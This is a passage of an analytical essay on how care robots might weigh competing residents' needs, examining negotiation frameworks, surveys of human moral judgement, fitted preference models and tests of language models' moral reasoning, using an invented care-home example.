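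Some preferences rest on mistakes. For example, Mrs Vega may be refusing an alert because she has forgotten her last fall. If so, the robot should remind her of it and ask again. If she still refuses, the robot has a better reason to respect her answer than before.

*Adaptive preferences*, which people form by adjusting to what they think they can get, are harder to deal with. Mrs Vega hates to bother people, perhaps because she has spent years among caregivers who were too busy to come. If the scenarios led the robot to rank "not bothering anyone" above her safety, it would leave her alone and treat the effects of understaffing as her moral outlook. Her ratings wouldn't correct the robot, because she would be satisfied.

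Misselhorn wants to avoid a robot that merely maximises preferences, and the fixed list of values helps to some extent. If a user enjoyed insulting the neighbours, the robot would not have to count this as a value. But the list determines only which values count, so a resident can still rank her own health last, whether or not she has good reasons.

Sen and Nussbaum developed the capability approach partly in response to adaptive preferences, and it suggests a stronger safeguard. It focuses on what people are able to do, and leaves them free not to do it. The home could guarantee that the robot offers to accompany Mrs Vega every night, whatever her profile says, and let her decline each time. The offer might annoy a resident who really wants to be left alone, but a resident who has stopped expecting help would learn that it is available.

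A profile could also store the reasons for a resident's choices. Two residents might both refuse night-time alerts, one because she doesn't want anyone to see her undressed and the other because she thinks the caregiver is tired. They would get the same ranking from the scenarios, but the second might gladly accept help from the robot. Ramanayake and Nallur's program already records the value behind each of the practitioner's verdicts, and a home could ask residents for the values behind their choices.

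Even then, the robot would store the reason but could not judge whether it was a good one. Mrs Vega's wish to spare the caregiver is a moral and generous reason, but it may rest on a false belief about how much the caregiver minds. A person who knew them both could tell her if she was wrong.

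## Choosing between people who hold different values

An ethical profile records how its owner wants a robot to treat them. Mrs Vega and Mr Holt may both have one, but disagree about who should go first when they call together. Mr Holt might rank pain above everything else, while Mrs Vega might think that anyone who has already waited should be next. The home could ignore both opinions and apply its own formula. A group of software engineers, most of them in L'Aquila, Italy, has tried having the profiles negotiate instead.

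### Two robots at one lift

*RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025) describes and tests software of the same name for robots that each serve one person and sometimes need the same thing, such as a lift or a narrow corridor. Each user's profile is a list of *dispositions*, such as "give precedence to elderly people". The user grades each disposition by importance and can grade it differently for an airport and a hospital. The user also reports their status by marking each condition true or false.

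In the paper's airport example, two robots are guiding wheelchair users to a lift that has room for only one of them. Alice is an athlete with an injured leg. Bob is elderly and his flight is about to board. Alice has given precedence grades of 5 to people in an emergency, 3 to injured people and 2 to elderly people. Bob's robot first discloses only that he is elderly. Alice's robot compares 2 with 3, refuses to give way and replies that she is injured. Bob's robot also refuses, and adds that his flight is about to board. By Alice's grades, his claim is now worth 2 + 5 = 7, so her robot lets him go first.

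Neither robot has access to the other user's grades. Each discloses one condition at a time, starting with the one its user cares about most, so that no one reveals more than necessary. If neither side gives way, the robots apply a fixed rule, such as first come, first served. They negotiate only about what the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls *soft ethics*, the preferences people may reasonably hold within laws and other binding rules. He calls those rules *hard ethics*.

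Memon and colleagues ran the software on two small wheeled robots with ten invented users. They tried all 45 pairs in an airport and a hospital setting, four times each. The robots reached agreement in 77.8% of the airport runs and 73.3% of the hospital runs, in 0.67 seconds on average. In the remaining runs, neither user's profile favoured the other person enough for either robot to give way. The result differed between settings for 16 pairs, because people had graded the same dispositions differently.

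### One robot with two profiles

The care home has only one robot. Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, adapt the method to a robot that is already helping one person when somebody else asks for help. The robot holds both profiles and switches between them, making an offer for one user and then judging it by the other user's ranks. The method needs four definitions:

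- A *profile* ranks each disposition from 1 to 5 for the current context.
- An *offer* consists of what a user wants and some or all of the conditions that are true of them.
- The *ethical impact* of an offer is the sum of the ranks of all the dispositions its conditions trigger. It depends on whose ranks the robot uses.
- The *utility* of an offer to the person receiving it is its ethical impact minus the impact of that person's own complete claim, both by the receiver's ranks. The receiver's side accepts if the utility is above zero, so a tie counts as a refusal.

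The person who interrupts makes the first offer. After that the two sides alternate, and each new offer adds one condition.

The example is set in a shopping mall, with a different Alice and Bob. Alice has a small child with her and urgently needs a bathroom, and the robot is showing her the way. Bob, who is elderly, interrupts to ask for the pharmacy.

| Give precedence to | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
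|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| Disabled people | 2 | 3 |
| People in a hurry | 3 | 3 |
| People with health conditions | 5 | 3 |
| People with crowd anxiety | 3 | 1 |

The robot first offers Bob's age. By Alice's ranks this is worth 2, while her own child and hurry are worth 4 + 3 = 7, so her side refuses. The robot then offers Alice's child. By Bob's ranks a small child is worth 5 and his age is worth 4, so his side accepts. The robot continues to the bathroom.

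Bob loses his turn by his own standards. If he complained, the robot could point out that he himself ranks people with small children above elderly people. A robot using a formula with a vulnerability weight couldn't give that answer, because somebody else chose the weight. The method also avoids part of the difficulty of comparing one person's wellbeing with another's. It never compares Alice's 4 with Bob's 4, because each comparison uses only one person's ranks.

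### If Alice interrupts Bob

Now suppose that the robot is taking Bob to the pharmacy when Alice asks for the bathroom. If it first offers her child, Bob's side accepts by 5 to 4, as before, and the robot turns round. But if it first offers her hurry, his side compares 3 with 4 and doesn't accept. What happens next depends on a detail of the rule. In the paper's formula, the receiver's side

- accepts if the utility is above zero,
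- rejects the offer and makes one of its own if the utility is zero or less and i < n,
- quits otherwise.

Here i is the number of conditions in the offer and n is the number of offers the receiver could make. Bob has only one condition, so n = 1. Since i is also 1, it is not less than n, and his side quits. The talks end without agreement, so the first-come, first-served rule applies and the robot stays with Bob. The robot never takes Alice's child into account, though Bob's own ranking would have put Alice first because of the child.

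According to the explanation beside the formula, however, a user quits when they have no further conditions to reveal. Bob has not yet revealed his age. If his side reveals it, Alice's side refuses by 2 to 7 and adds her child as a condition alongside her hurry. That makes 8 against 4 by Bob's ranks, and his side accepts. RobEthiChor's rule would also give the robot to Alice. It allows a counter-offer when i equals n, and a side that has run out of conditions can send an empty offer so the other can continue.

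The order of disclosure could also get Alice the robot. Reichert and colleagues specify that one new condition is disclosed per round, but they don't specify the order. If the robot followed RobEthiChor and started with the condition Alice ranks highest, it would mention the child first. However, she would then get the robot only because she happens to rank children above hurry. If she ranked hurry at 5, the printed formula would not give her the robot, even though Bob's values had not changed.

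The same slip could matter in the care home. Suppose the robot is bringing water to Mr Holt, whose only condition is pain, when Mrs Vega interrupts. She has a failing memory and a history of falls, and her walking frame is out of reach. The printed formula would count only one of her three conditions.

### What the bargaining decides

When two robots negotiate, disclosing one condition at a time keeps some information from the other robot. A single robot already has everything. Reichert and colleagues keep the rounds because they allow step-by-step reasoning that the robot can explain, and they aim to keep each user from learning the other's conditions. But the rounds seldom affect the result. Adding a condition never lowers a claim, so if the talks run their full course, the robot could get nearly every answer by comparing the two complete claims twice, once by each person's ranks. There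 are four possibilities:

| Alice's ranks favour | Bob's ranks favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice | Alice goes first |
| Bob | Bob | Bob goes first |
| Alice | Bob | No agreement, so first come, first served |
| Bob | Alice | Whichever side accepts an offer first gives way |

A tie counts as favouring oneself. The mall example belongs in the top row.

In the third row, the fixed rule decides, as it would if nobody had filled in a profile. About a quarter of RobEthiChor's runs ended this way. A care home that adopted negotiation because it distrusted the queue would therefore still use the queue quite often, and in the cases where residents disagree most.

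The bottom row concerns people who would each let the other go first. Suppose Mr Holt is in pain and Mrs Vega is at risk of a fall. He ranks the risk of a fall at 5 and pain at 3, while she ranks pain at 4 and the risk of a fall at 2. If she interrupts him, her need outranks his by his own values, 5 to 3. If he interrupts her, his need outranks hers by her values, 4 to 2. Whoever interrupts gets the robot, so if they both kept calling, it could turn back several times without reaching either room.

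### Tests with ten invented users

Reichert and colleagues tested the framework on a simulated robot facing two rooms, each representing one request. They invented ten users, each with up to ten conditions and six ranked dispositions. Ten users make 45 pairs, and either person in a pair can interrupt the other, so there were 90 cases. The researchers worked out by hand who should win each case, then ran the software, which gave the same answer in all 90.

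They also timed it with larger profiles. A decision took about 1.0 second with ten dispositions and few active conditions, and usually 1.4 to 1.6 seconds with 100 dispositions and every condition active. Loading the interrupting user's data took about one second of this. RobEthiChor averaged 11.5 seconds with 100 active conditions, mainly because its two robots had to exchange every offer over a network. Its tests also ran on much weaker computers. Either system would be fast enough for a corridor with two calls and a few conditions.

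The perfect score shows that the program carries out the negotiation correctly, but not that the right person got the robot. The researchers derived the expected outcomes from the same profiles and statuses that they gave the software, so if a profile ranked elderly people at 1, the expected outcome did too. To test whether the right person got the robot, someone would have to judge the cases without using the ranks. There were also no real users to ask whether the results reflected their values.

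Reichert and colleagues acknowledge that using invented users limits what their test can establish, but say they did so in order to know the right answers in advance. They propose studies with real people, which could reveal gaps between the priorities people state and how they feel about the robot's decisions. Memon and colleagues say much the same about RobEthiChor, for which one researcher wrote the expected outcomes and a second checked them independently. This check can catch arithmetic errors, but not a bad method of valuing people.

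Reichert and colleagues also report that which user interrupted never made a difference. This is hard to reconcile with the printed formula, unless the software follows the explanation beside it or the ten users happened not to expose the problem. Whether the finding holds also depends on what counts as an outcome. When a pair reaches no agreement, the first come, first served rule leaves the robot with whoever already had it, so swapping the roles changes who is served even though the result is still "no agreement".

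### Adding up ranks

The framework formally defines a profile as an ordering of dispositions, but then adds up the numbers. The sum depends on how far Bob puts small children above disabled people, and an ordering shows only that he puts them higher.

By Bob's ranks, the claim of someone who is disabled and in a hurry is worth 3 + 3 = 6, which beats a parent with a small child at 5. If every 3 in his profile were a 2, that claim would be worth 4 and the parent would win. Bob would still put children first, then elderly people, then disabled people, people in a hurry and people with health conditions, and finally people with crowd anxiety. He may never have thought about which numbers express this order.

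Alice's win over Bob in the mall doesn't have this weakness, because any numbers that kept their two orderings would give the same winner. By Bob's ranks the child is enough to outweigh age, and by Alice's the child and the hurry each outweigh it. The exact numbers can change the result when several lesser considerations compete with one greater one. A home could deal with that by asking residents about combinations directly. It might ask Mr Holt whether someone who is lonely and in a hurry should go before someone in pain, then adjust his numbers to match his answer.

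Reichert and colleagues justify the sum by its similarity to utilitarianism, but the resemblance is loose. The robot adds up how much one person cares about various kinds of people, whereas a utilitarian robot would estimate how much good each visit does and add up the good for everyone. Designers decide in advance which dispositions each kind of request affects, but the framework does not otherwise measure what the help would achieve. If Bob's status includes only his age, his claim is worth 4 whether he needs the pharmacy for heart medicine or cough drops.

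Two of the framework's designers, Marco Autili and Mashal Afzal Memon, have since pointed to the same difficulty with sums. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), they and their colleagues argue that ethical values are often incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures them all, and that a negotiation should handle them without reducing them to a single utility function. They don't yet offer a method for doing this. Memon and colleagues had already said that their encoding was neither the best nor the only way to represent ethical preferences.

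### Long lists of conditions

The robot adds ranks, so a person with many conditions has an advantage. Using the ranks from Alice in the mall, somebody who is elderly, disabled and anxious in crowds has a claim of 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, which is stronger than the claim of 5 held by somebody with only a health condition. Each condition is either true or false, so a health condition counts for 5 whether it is hay fever or angina.

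One of the pairs in RobEthiChor's hospital tests shows how small the margins can be. The Alice in this pair is injured, pregnant, receiving prenatal care, distressed and stressed by crowds. Bob is elderly, injured, distressed and not a native speaker, and has health problems related to his age. Bob's robot gave way. If each condition triggers the disposition that fits it best, the sums by Bob's own grades are these:

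| Alice's conditions | Grade | Bob's conditions | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured | 3 | Injured | 3 |
| Distressed | 3 | Distressed | 3 |
| Prenatal care (a medical need) | 4 | Health problems (a medical need) | 4 |
| Pregnant | 3 | Not a native speaker | 2 |
| Stressed by crowds | 1 | Elderly | 1 |
| **Total** | **14** | **Total** | **13** |

Alice wins by one point, and the scoring counts her pregnancy twice, once as pregnancy and once as a medical need. Without the separate entry for prenatal care, Bob would have led by 13 points to 10. He would also have led by 16 to 13 under Alice's own grades, so he would have gone first. There may be good reasons to let a pregnant woman go first, but her priority should not depend on how many headings her pregnancy appears under.

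As a partial safeguard, the formula counts each disposition once, however many conditions trigger it, so a patient with three medical needs gets no more for them than a patient with one. The result then depends on how designers divide up the dispositions. Mrs Vega would get two ranks for much the same weakness if they listed "people who may fall" and "people who cannot stand unaided" separately, but only one if they used a single entry for both. Reichert and colleagues recognise that designers may build in their own ethical views in this way, and recommend that ethicists or groups of users help draw up the list.

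### False claims and withheld ones

If certain conditions give people priority for the robot's help, people have a reason to invent them. Reichert and colleagues reply that the robot has a fixed set of emergency categories, some of which require proof. For example, a passenger who claims that a flight is about to leave has to scan a boarding pass. The robot detects other conditions with its sensors. Otherwise, the researchers assume that users cooperate and trust the robot. They leave deliberate deception to future work, in which the robot might treat unproven claims as only probably true or adjust how much it trusts each person.

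This is reasonable at an airport gate, where staff can check a boarding pass, but less so in a care home, where much of what matters cannot be checked. A sensor would tell the robot little about Mr Holt's back pain. If the robot treated his claim as 70% likely to be true, it would discount the claim by 30% even when he was telling the truth, which would be unfair to him because he is often in pain.

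Withheld conditions are the opposite problem. Users may keep any condition private, and the robot then leaves it out of the negotiation, even if they get a worse result. Mrs Vega might not disclose her memory condition because she is embarrassed about it. She has a right to do so, but the people with the most to hide may also benefit most from disclosure. Withholding a condition also doesn't guarantee that it stays secret. If the robot suddenly left Mr Holt for Mrs Vega's room, and he knew how he had ranked things, he could work out that something about her outweighed his pain.

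### When the other person ranks frailty low

A more serious problem for vulnerable people is that their claims depend on what others care about. Suppose that the robot is on its way to Mr Holt when Mrs Vega calls from across the corridor. He is in pain and has already waited once tonight. She may fall. Their ranks are:

| Give precedence to | Mrs Vega's rank | Mr Holt's rank |
|---|---|---|
| People who may fall | 2 | 3 |
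| People in pain | 4 | 4 |
| People who have already waited | 3 | 3 |

Under Mr Holt's ranks, he scores 7 and Mrs Vega scores 3. Under hers, he scores 7 and she scores 2. Both profiles favour him, so the framework reports this as the outcome both would consider most ethical, and Mrs Vega sets off for the bathroom without her walking frame.

Mrs Vega could change her profile to rank falls at 5 and the other two at 1. By her ranks she would then lead by 5 to 2, and her side would no longer give way. But Mr Holt's side wouldn't either, so the robot would stay with him under first come, first served. When Mrs Vega interrupts, she gets the robot only if his ranks favour her. Her own profile can only let her yield, which she was already inclined to do.

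Reichert and colleagues answer the charge that such profiles are selfish by pointing out that a rank applies to everybody, so if Mr Holt ranks pain at 4, it counts for 4 in anyone else's claim too. This stops him from reserving a privilege for himself by name, but he still knows that he has a bad back and has never had a fall. John Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice as if they didn't know their own place in society, so that they couldn't tailor the principles to suit themselves. Mr Holt knows his own circumstances when he fills in his profile, so he can tailor his ranks to them. He may do so without meaning to, since people often take the troubles they know more seriously than those they have only heard of.

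The other reply is that hard ethics comes first. An emergency can overrule the negotiation at any point, and the robot then does whatever its built-in rules require. This would probably protect Mrs Vega after she had fallen. Whether it protects her before that depends on whether the home counts a frail woman getting up without her frame as an emergency. If it does, the profiles don't affect what the robot does.

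The home may do best to set a rule that overrides the negotiation, such as maximin for dangerous situations or a minimum service rate for everyone, and let the profiles settle the rest. Residents could then decide between themselves whether a lonely person's wish for company comes before another's wish for a newspaper, but they would not vote on whether to protect someone from a fall.

### Three residents and no winner

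Both systems negotiate between two people at a time. Reichert and colleagues suggest handling larger groups by running several two-person negotiations and combining the results, which would need a further policy. They mention a case where several people who interrupt agree on who should go first, but the person the robot is serving disagrees.

Even when every pair reaches agreement, there may be no overall winner. Suppose Mr Holt is in pain, Mrs Vega may fall, and a third resident, Mr Osei, is lonely. Each has one condition, and they rank the three like this:

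| Give precedence to | Mr Holt | Mrs Vega | Mr Osei |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in pain | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| People who may fall | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Lonely people | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Mr Holt takes priority over Mrs Vega by 3 to 2. By the same margin, Mrs Vega takes priority over Mr Osei, and Mr Osei takes priority over Mr Holt. None of the three disputes any of these results, yet the results form a cycle, which voting theorists call Condorcet's paradox. The robot could break the cycle by serving whoever called first or by drawing lots, but it couldn't claim that its choice followed from the three profiles.

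Adding all three profiles together would not help here, since each condition gets 6 points. In other cases a total would produce a winner, but it would also bring back the comparison that the two-person method avoids. A resident who used the whole scale from 1 to 5 would have more influence than one who rated everything 3 or 4, even if both cared equally strongly.

Sometimes the home can avoid choosing between values. Reichert and colleagues suggest that if there is another robot, the first could ask it to help the person who wasn't chosen. They also consider giving someone who interrupts a small disadvantage when the current task is nearly done. For example, if the robot is already at Mr Holt's door with his water, it might as well give it to him before going to help the person who interrupted.

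### Ethics as something to find out while running

Negotiation is part of a wider proposal by Autili and colleagues to treat people's ethical preferences as *runtime requirements*, which the system has to find out, monitor and revise while it operates. Designers usually settle a machine's values before it enters service. Autili and colleagues give the example of an environmental monitoring drone. How much it may disturb wildlife can depend on the season, and how much it may record depends on who lives nearby. Aviation law always limits what the drone may do, but there may be several defensible ways to fly within the law.

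On this view, designers would specify how the system arrives at its values rather than the values themselves. They would decide how it collects preferences, how it detects conflicts and which limits negotiation may not cross. In the care home, this might mean asking Mr Holt to review his ranks every few months, or after he sees another resident fall. Autili and colleagues propose this as a research agenda and have not built or tested such a system.

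Autili and colleagues leave open how a negotiation can account for people who are affected but cannot or do not take part, which is a pressing question for people like Mrs Vega. A resident with advanced dementia may never fill in a profile. One option Reichert and colleagues describe is to start from default ranks and adapt them over time, but a resident who gives no feedback would keep the defaults, and the designers would in effect be negotiating on her behalf. The night caregiver, who has to deal with whatever the robot leaves undone, has no profile either. Autili and colleagues also ask how a system can learn from feedback without letting people manipulate it, and they require that it not unduly favour anyone's values where no rule settles the matter.

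They want a record of the preferences and circumstances behind every such decision, so that others can check it later. This conflicts with the privacy measures in both negotiation systems, which delete users' data when the negotiation or the task is over. If Mr Holt asked in the morning why the robot had left him, the data needed to explain it would be gone. The robot would also have no record that he had waited, unless he or someone else entered it as a condition the next time he called. Memon and colleagues say that fairness of allocation is outside the scope of their work. A home that wanted to be fair to him over a month would need at least a log of who waited and for how long, which it could keep without storing anyone's ranks or diagnosis.

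## How closely robots' choices match careful human judgement

To find out whether the robot chose well, the home would need to compare its choices with those of people who had thought carefully about the same cases. A month's log of who waited would show only what the robot did.

A robot can match human judgement in its *verdicts*, by going to Mrs Vega whenever good nurses would. It can also share the nurses' *reasons*. A robot that goes to her because her room is nearer reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. It can also be *reliable in unfamiliar cases*, such as an evening when Mrs Vega calls because another resident has collapsed in her doorway. A robot that learned its verdicts from the wrong features may agree with the nurses in many familiar cases and then fail in this one.

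The two ethicists in Ramanayake and Nallur's study approved of most of what the simulated robots did, but those cases involved one resident and one medicine. Most of the evidence on choices between people is indirect and comes from surveys, studies of who should get a donated kidney, and tests of language models that a care robot might use.

### Whose judgement to compare it with

Robots' choices could be compared with the judgement of the public, ethicists, care workers or residents, but these groups disagree. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Krütli and colleagues which found that ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred significantly different policies for allocating organs.

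People who work in the same field can disagree too. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* describes a study by Kim and colleagues about an older person who asks a robot to stop filming in the bathroom, where it is watching for falls. Medical staff wanted the robot to respect the request immediately. Caregivers thought they needed the robot to keep watching to do their job, even if that compromised the person's dignity somewhat. The same groups largely agreed about a person who ignored a reminder to take medicine.

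A claim that a robot agrees with human judgement 90% of the time means little unless we know whose judgement it was. Members of the public have no stake in whether the robot helps Mrs Vega or Mr Holt first, but few of them have helped a frail person to the bathroom at night. Care workers know how falls happen, but they also benefit from a robot that saves them trips. Residents live with the robot's choices, and two of them are competing for its help tonight. The home could reasonably rely on the nurses to say how dangerous the walk is and on the residents to say what waiting is like, then ask people with no interest in the outcome to weigh the danger against the wait.

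### Deceiving an older adult and a child

In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) surveyed 100 members of the public and 22 ethics experts about well-meant deception. In one scenario, an older adult is getting frustrated while sorting pills, and a deception might keep them at the task. In the other, an adult or a robot could let a frustrated child win at Connect Four by playing badly or letting the child cheat. Members of the public gave their own opinions, while the experts said what various ethical theories would allow.

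The researchers, at Georgia Tech and Penn State, tested whether people judged deception differently in the two scenarios. The table gives the p-value for each test, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if people were equally willing to allow deception in both scenarios. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Basis for the answers | One mistake by the adult and one by the child | Half the pills wrong, five games lost in a row |
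|---|---|---|
| Members of the public's own opinions | 0.055 | below 0.0001 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.219 | 0.002 |
| Kantian ethics | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| Rawls's theory of justice | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Ethics of care | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.125 | 0.008 |

Wherever the difference was significant, people were stricter about the pills. This is sensible, since a mistake with medicine can kill, while winning a game unfairly does a child little harm. By this standard, a robot could let Mr Holt win at cards but shouldn't tell Mrs Vega that she had sorted her tablets correctly when she hadn't.

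The survey is weaker evidence about how ethicists compare with the public. The experts reported what a theory implies, which may not be what they believe. They could also answer "uncertain", while members of the public had to say yes or no. The researchers left out the "uncertain" answers, which made up 22% of the experts' answers about pills and 38% of those about the game. The expert results also depend on very few people. For a test of this kind, the p-value of 0.031 for the ethics of care means that only six experts gave different answers in the two scenarios, though all six differed in the same direction. With so few answers, the result for Rawls's theory doesn't show that it treats pills and games alike.

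The survey measured only people's judgements, and nobody compared them with what a robot did. It also varied the person's age and the danger together, so it cannot show whether people were protecting someone old or avoiding a serious accident.

### What people in a nursing home want

*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* examines people's reasons rather than their verdicts. The researchers interviewed or held group discussions with 23 people at a nursing home: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. The planned robot would remind residents about therapy appointments and walk with them to the therapy room. In the interviews, participants talked about what mattered in each task, then chose the three most important values from a set of 14 cards. The researchers identified 22 values. Participants mentioned competence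 most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety.

Every group agreed that a resident who refuses to go to therapy should have the final say, but every group except the residents also wanted the robot to try some persuasion first. Two relatives thought the robot should have some authority, as long as it was polite. Caregivers were less willing to let residents decide whether to walk back alone, and one said that safety comes first for some residents. The residents also disagreed with each other. One was content for the robot to knock and come in, while another wanted it to wait for permission.

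The study provides little evidence about who should get the robot's time. The fairness card defined the value as decent behaviour and a fair, honest attitude towards others, so residents mostly talked about courtesy, such as a formal manner of address. The robot would also accompany only one person at a time, which gave participants little reason to think about competing needs. The task also affected how often they mentioned each value. The researchers suggest that autonomy came up less than safety because it became an issue mainly when somebody refused therapy, whereas a resident could fall at any point on the way there.

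A designer could use the findings to decide which reasons a robot must take into account, but not how to rank Mrs Vega's safety against Mr Holt's pain. The five residents also had to be able to take part in an interview or a group discussion, so probably none of them had advanced dementia.

### Learning weights from choices

Another approach is to collect people's verdicts on many cases and work out which weights would explain them. A common tool for this is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, used for choices between kidney patients. It gives each patient a priority score, which is a weighted sum of their features. The bigger the gap between two scores, the likelier the model considers it that a person will choose the patient with the higher one. For a choice between A and B,

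ln(P(A) ÷ P(B)) = β₁(a₁ − b₁) + β₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of choosing options A and B, a₁ and b₁ are the options' values for the first feature, and β₁ is the weight of that feature.

Suppose a nurse reads descriptions of many pairs of residents and says whom she would help first. Each description gives the danger of a fall from 0 to 3, pain from 0 to 3, and the number of times the resident has already waited tonight. If two residents differ only by one point of pain, and in such cases she picks the one in more pain two times out of three, the odds are 2 to 1 and the weight for pain is ln 2, or about 0.7. Most pairs differ in several ways at once, so a program searches for the set of weights that makes all her actual choices most probable. It might arrive at these:

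| Feature | Weight | Mrs Vega | Mr Holt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of a fall | 1.0 | 3 × 1.0 = 3.0 | 0 |
| Pain | 0.7 | 0 | 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 |
| Earlier waits tonight | 0.5 | 0 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| **Priority score** | | **3.0** | **1.9** |

The gap is 1.1, which corresponds to odds of about 3 to 1, so the model predicts that the nurse would choose Mrs Vega 75% of the time. If Mr Holt had waited three times, his score would be 2.9 and the prediction would fall to about 52%. A robot that always goes to the resident with the higher score would choose Mrs Vega on both evenings, even though the model predicts that the nurse would choose each resident almost equally often on the second.

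Nobody had to choose these weights in advance, unlike the home's vulnerability weight of 1.5. But they describe only this nurse's behaviour, including any bad habits. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) found that models fitted to individuals performed better than a model fitted to a group, so a single set of weights for the whole night staff might not represent any of them well.

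### When people disagree with themselves

Fitting a model makes sense only if people have fairly stable views. To check this, Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the second and larger of their two studies, they described patients by the years of life they would gain, elderly dependants, years on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. Each session had 60 questions and included six cases twice, with the patients and features in a different order to make the repeats harder to recognise.

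The researchers measured *stability* as the share of times a person gave their most frequent answer. In three easy cases, where almost everyone agreed, average stability among the 52 participants analysed was at least 99%. In three controversial cases, it was between 86% and 88%. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would score about 59% over 20 repetitions. Only five participants never changed an answer.

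People took longer when they departed from their usual answer, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. They also changed their answers more often when the fitted model gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that many of them found the choice close or didn't mind which patient was chosen. The inconsistency would still matter to patients, including Mr Holt if the nurse's mood affected whether she chose him or Mrs Vega.

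The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, and models of different people agreed on about 73%. When the researchers simulated participants who always followed fixed rules, two models of the same simulated person still agreed on only 89%. More than half of the roughly 20% disagreement between models of the same real person therefore came from fitting each model to so few answers, rather than from people contradicting themselves.

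Inconsistency in people's verdicts limits how closely a robot can match them. If a nurse gives her usual answer 86% of the time in hard cases, a robot that always gives that answer will agree with her 86% of the time. It could agree more often only by predicting and copying her lapses, which would be undesirable. Collecting more easy cases doesn't solve the problem, because they reveal little about how she weighs a fall against pain. Hard cases reveal more, but her answers to them are less stable.

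The participants were online volunteers, mostly in the United States, who had nothing at stake. Experienced nurses might be more consistent in their judgements, or less consistent because they can imagine what happens to the person left waiting.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

The verdicts alone don't show how people reach them. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public, who imagined sitting on a hospital committee designing rules for allocating kidneys. The participants chose between the patients in each of three pairs and explained their thinking aloud.

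Ten of the 20 participants used a threshold or some other rule that gave extra units unequal weight. One counted having children only as yes or no, reasoning that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether there is one child or two. Several ignored small differences, such as two years on the waiting list. Some made one feature depend on another, counting dependants only if they were young. A simple weighted sum cannot represent any of these rules, because it gives every additional child or year the same weight regardless of the rest of the case.

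The care home's nurse might reason in the same way, counting earlier waits only when nobody is in danger. The fitted model adds 0.5 to Mr Holt's score for each wait, even when Mrs Vega is in danger. After four waits his score is 1.4 + 2.0 = 3.4, above her 3.0, so the robot leaves her to walk without her frame. Designers could add a term that cancels the effect of waits whenever someone is in danger, but they would first have to learn the nurse's rule, most quickly by asking her.

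People also had different reasons for using the same feature. Some gave priority to patients who had waited longest because their need was urgent, some because they had suffered longer on dialysis, and others because it was fair. They might all give waiting time the same weight. But if a new treatment made dialysis painless, people who cared about suffering would have reason to lower that weight, unlike those who cared about fairness. A model that contains only the weight doesn't distinguish between these reasons, so it may predict every familiar case correctly and still fail in an unfamiliar one.

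Four participants changed their minds as they talked, and six were unsure of some judgements or wanted more information. Careful judgement partly involves such changes and doubts, but in a survey that records only the choices, a change of mind would count as an error.

Some evidence still supports the weighted sum, which many participants picked from a list of five strategies as the best description of how they had decided. However, they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. In Boerstler and colleagues' studies, a more flexible model, which can represent thresholds, predicted about 90% of a person's choices. Explanations can also be unreliable, since people may invent a reason after choosing, and some interviewees confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. A care home could use a fitted model to propose an order for the calls, and talk regularly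 with nurses to find out where the model goes wrong.

### Language models and philosophers

A robot that uses a language model needs no list of features and can give reasons in words. Jiang and colleagues presented an early attempt at building moral judgement this way in 2021. Their system, Delphi, was trained on moral judgements from crowds of ordinary people. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue that predicting people's verdicts is different from reasoning well. A program that perfectly predicted how people answer arithmetic questions would reproduce their mistakes. They also cite Albrecht and colleagues, who could reverse language models' moral verdicts by rewording a case without changing anything morally important.

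Kilov and colleagues instead tested how well six language models and some members of the public reasoned about 12 short moral stories from earlier research. Each had to identify the features that mattered, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what other information would help. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs without knowing who had written them. No model's answers were judged significantly worse than the human ones on any of the five tasks, and several models did better. GPT-4o had the largest lead, 0.33 on the Bradley–Terry scale for identifying the features that mattered. This is a modest advantage, equivalent to winning about 58% of comparisons with the human answers.

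The stories in the first experiment may have been in the models' training data, and earlier researchers had already removed most irrelevant details. For a second experiment, the team took 12 unpublished stories, toned down the moral language and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. This time, three models did significantly worse than members of the public at identifying what mattered. The weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would win about 41% of comparisons. None of the models was significantly better or worse than the public at explaining why the features mattered or drawing a conclusion. A care robot also has to identify what matters among many irrelevant details, such as a walking frame in a room full of other objects.

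Professional philosophers also answered the new stories, and scored no better than members of the public. The people judging the answers were not philosophers and may have missed what the philosophers did well, so this result does not show that ethical training is useless. The researchers had also chosen the best human response to each story, so both human groups were stronger than average. Differences in style may have influenced the judges too, since such comparisons partly measure whether an answer sounds like an expert's. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) mentions a related result by Dillion and colleagues, in which a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in *perceived* moral expertise.

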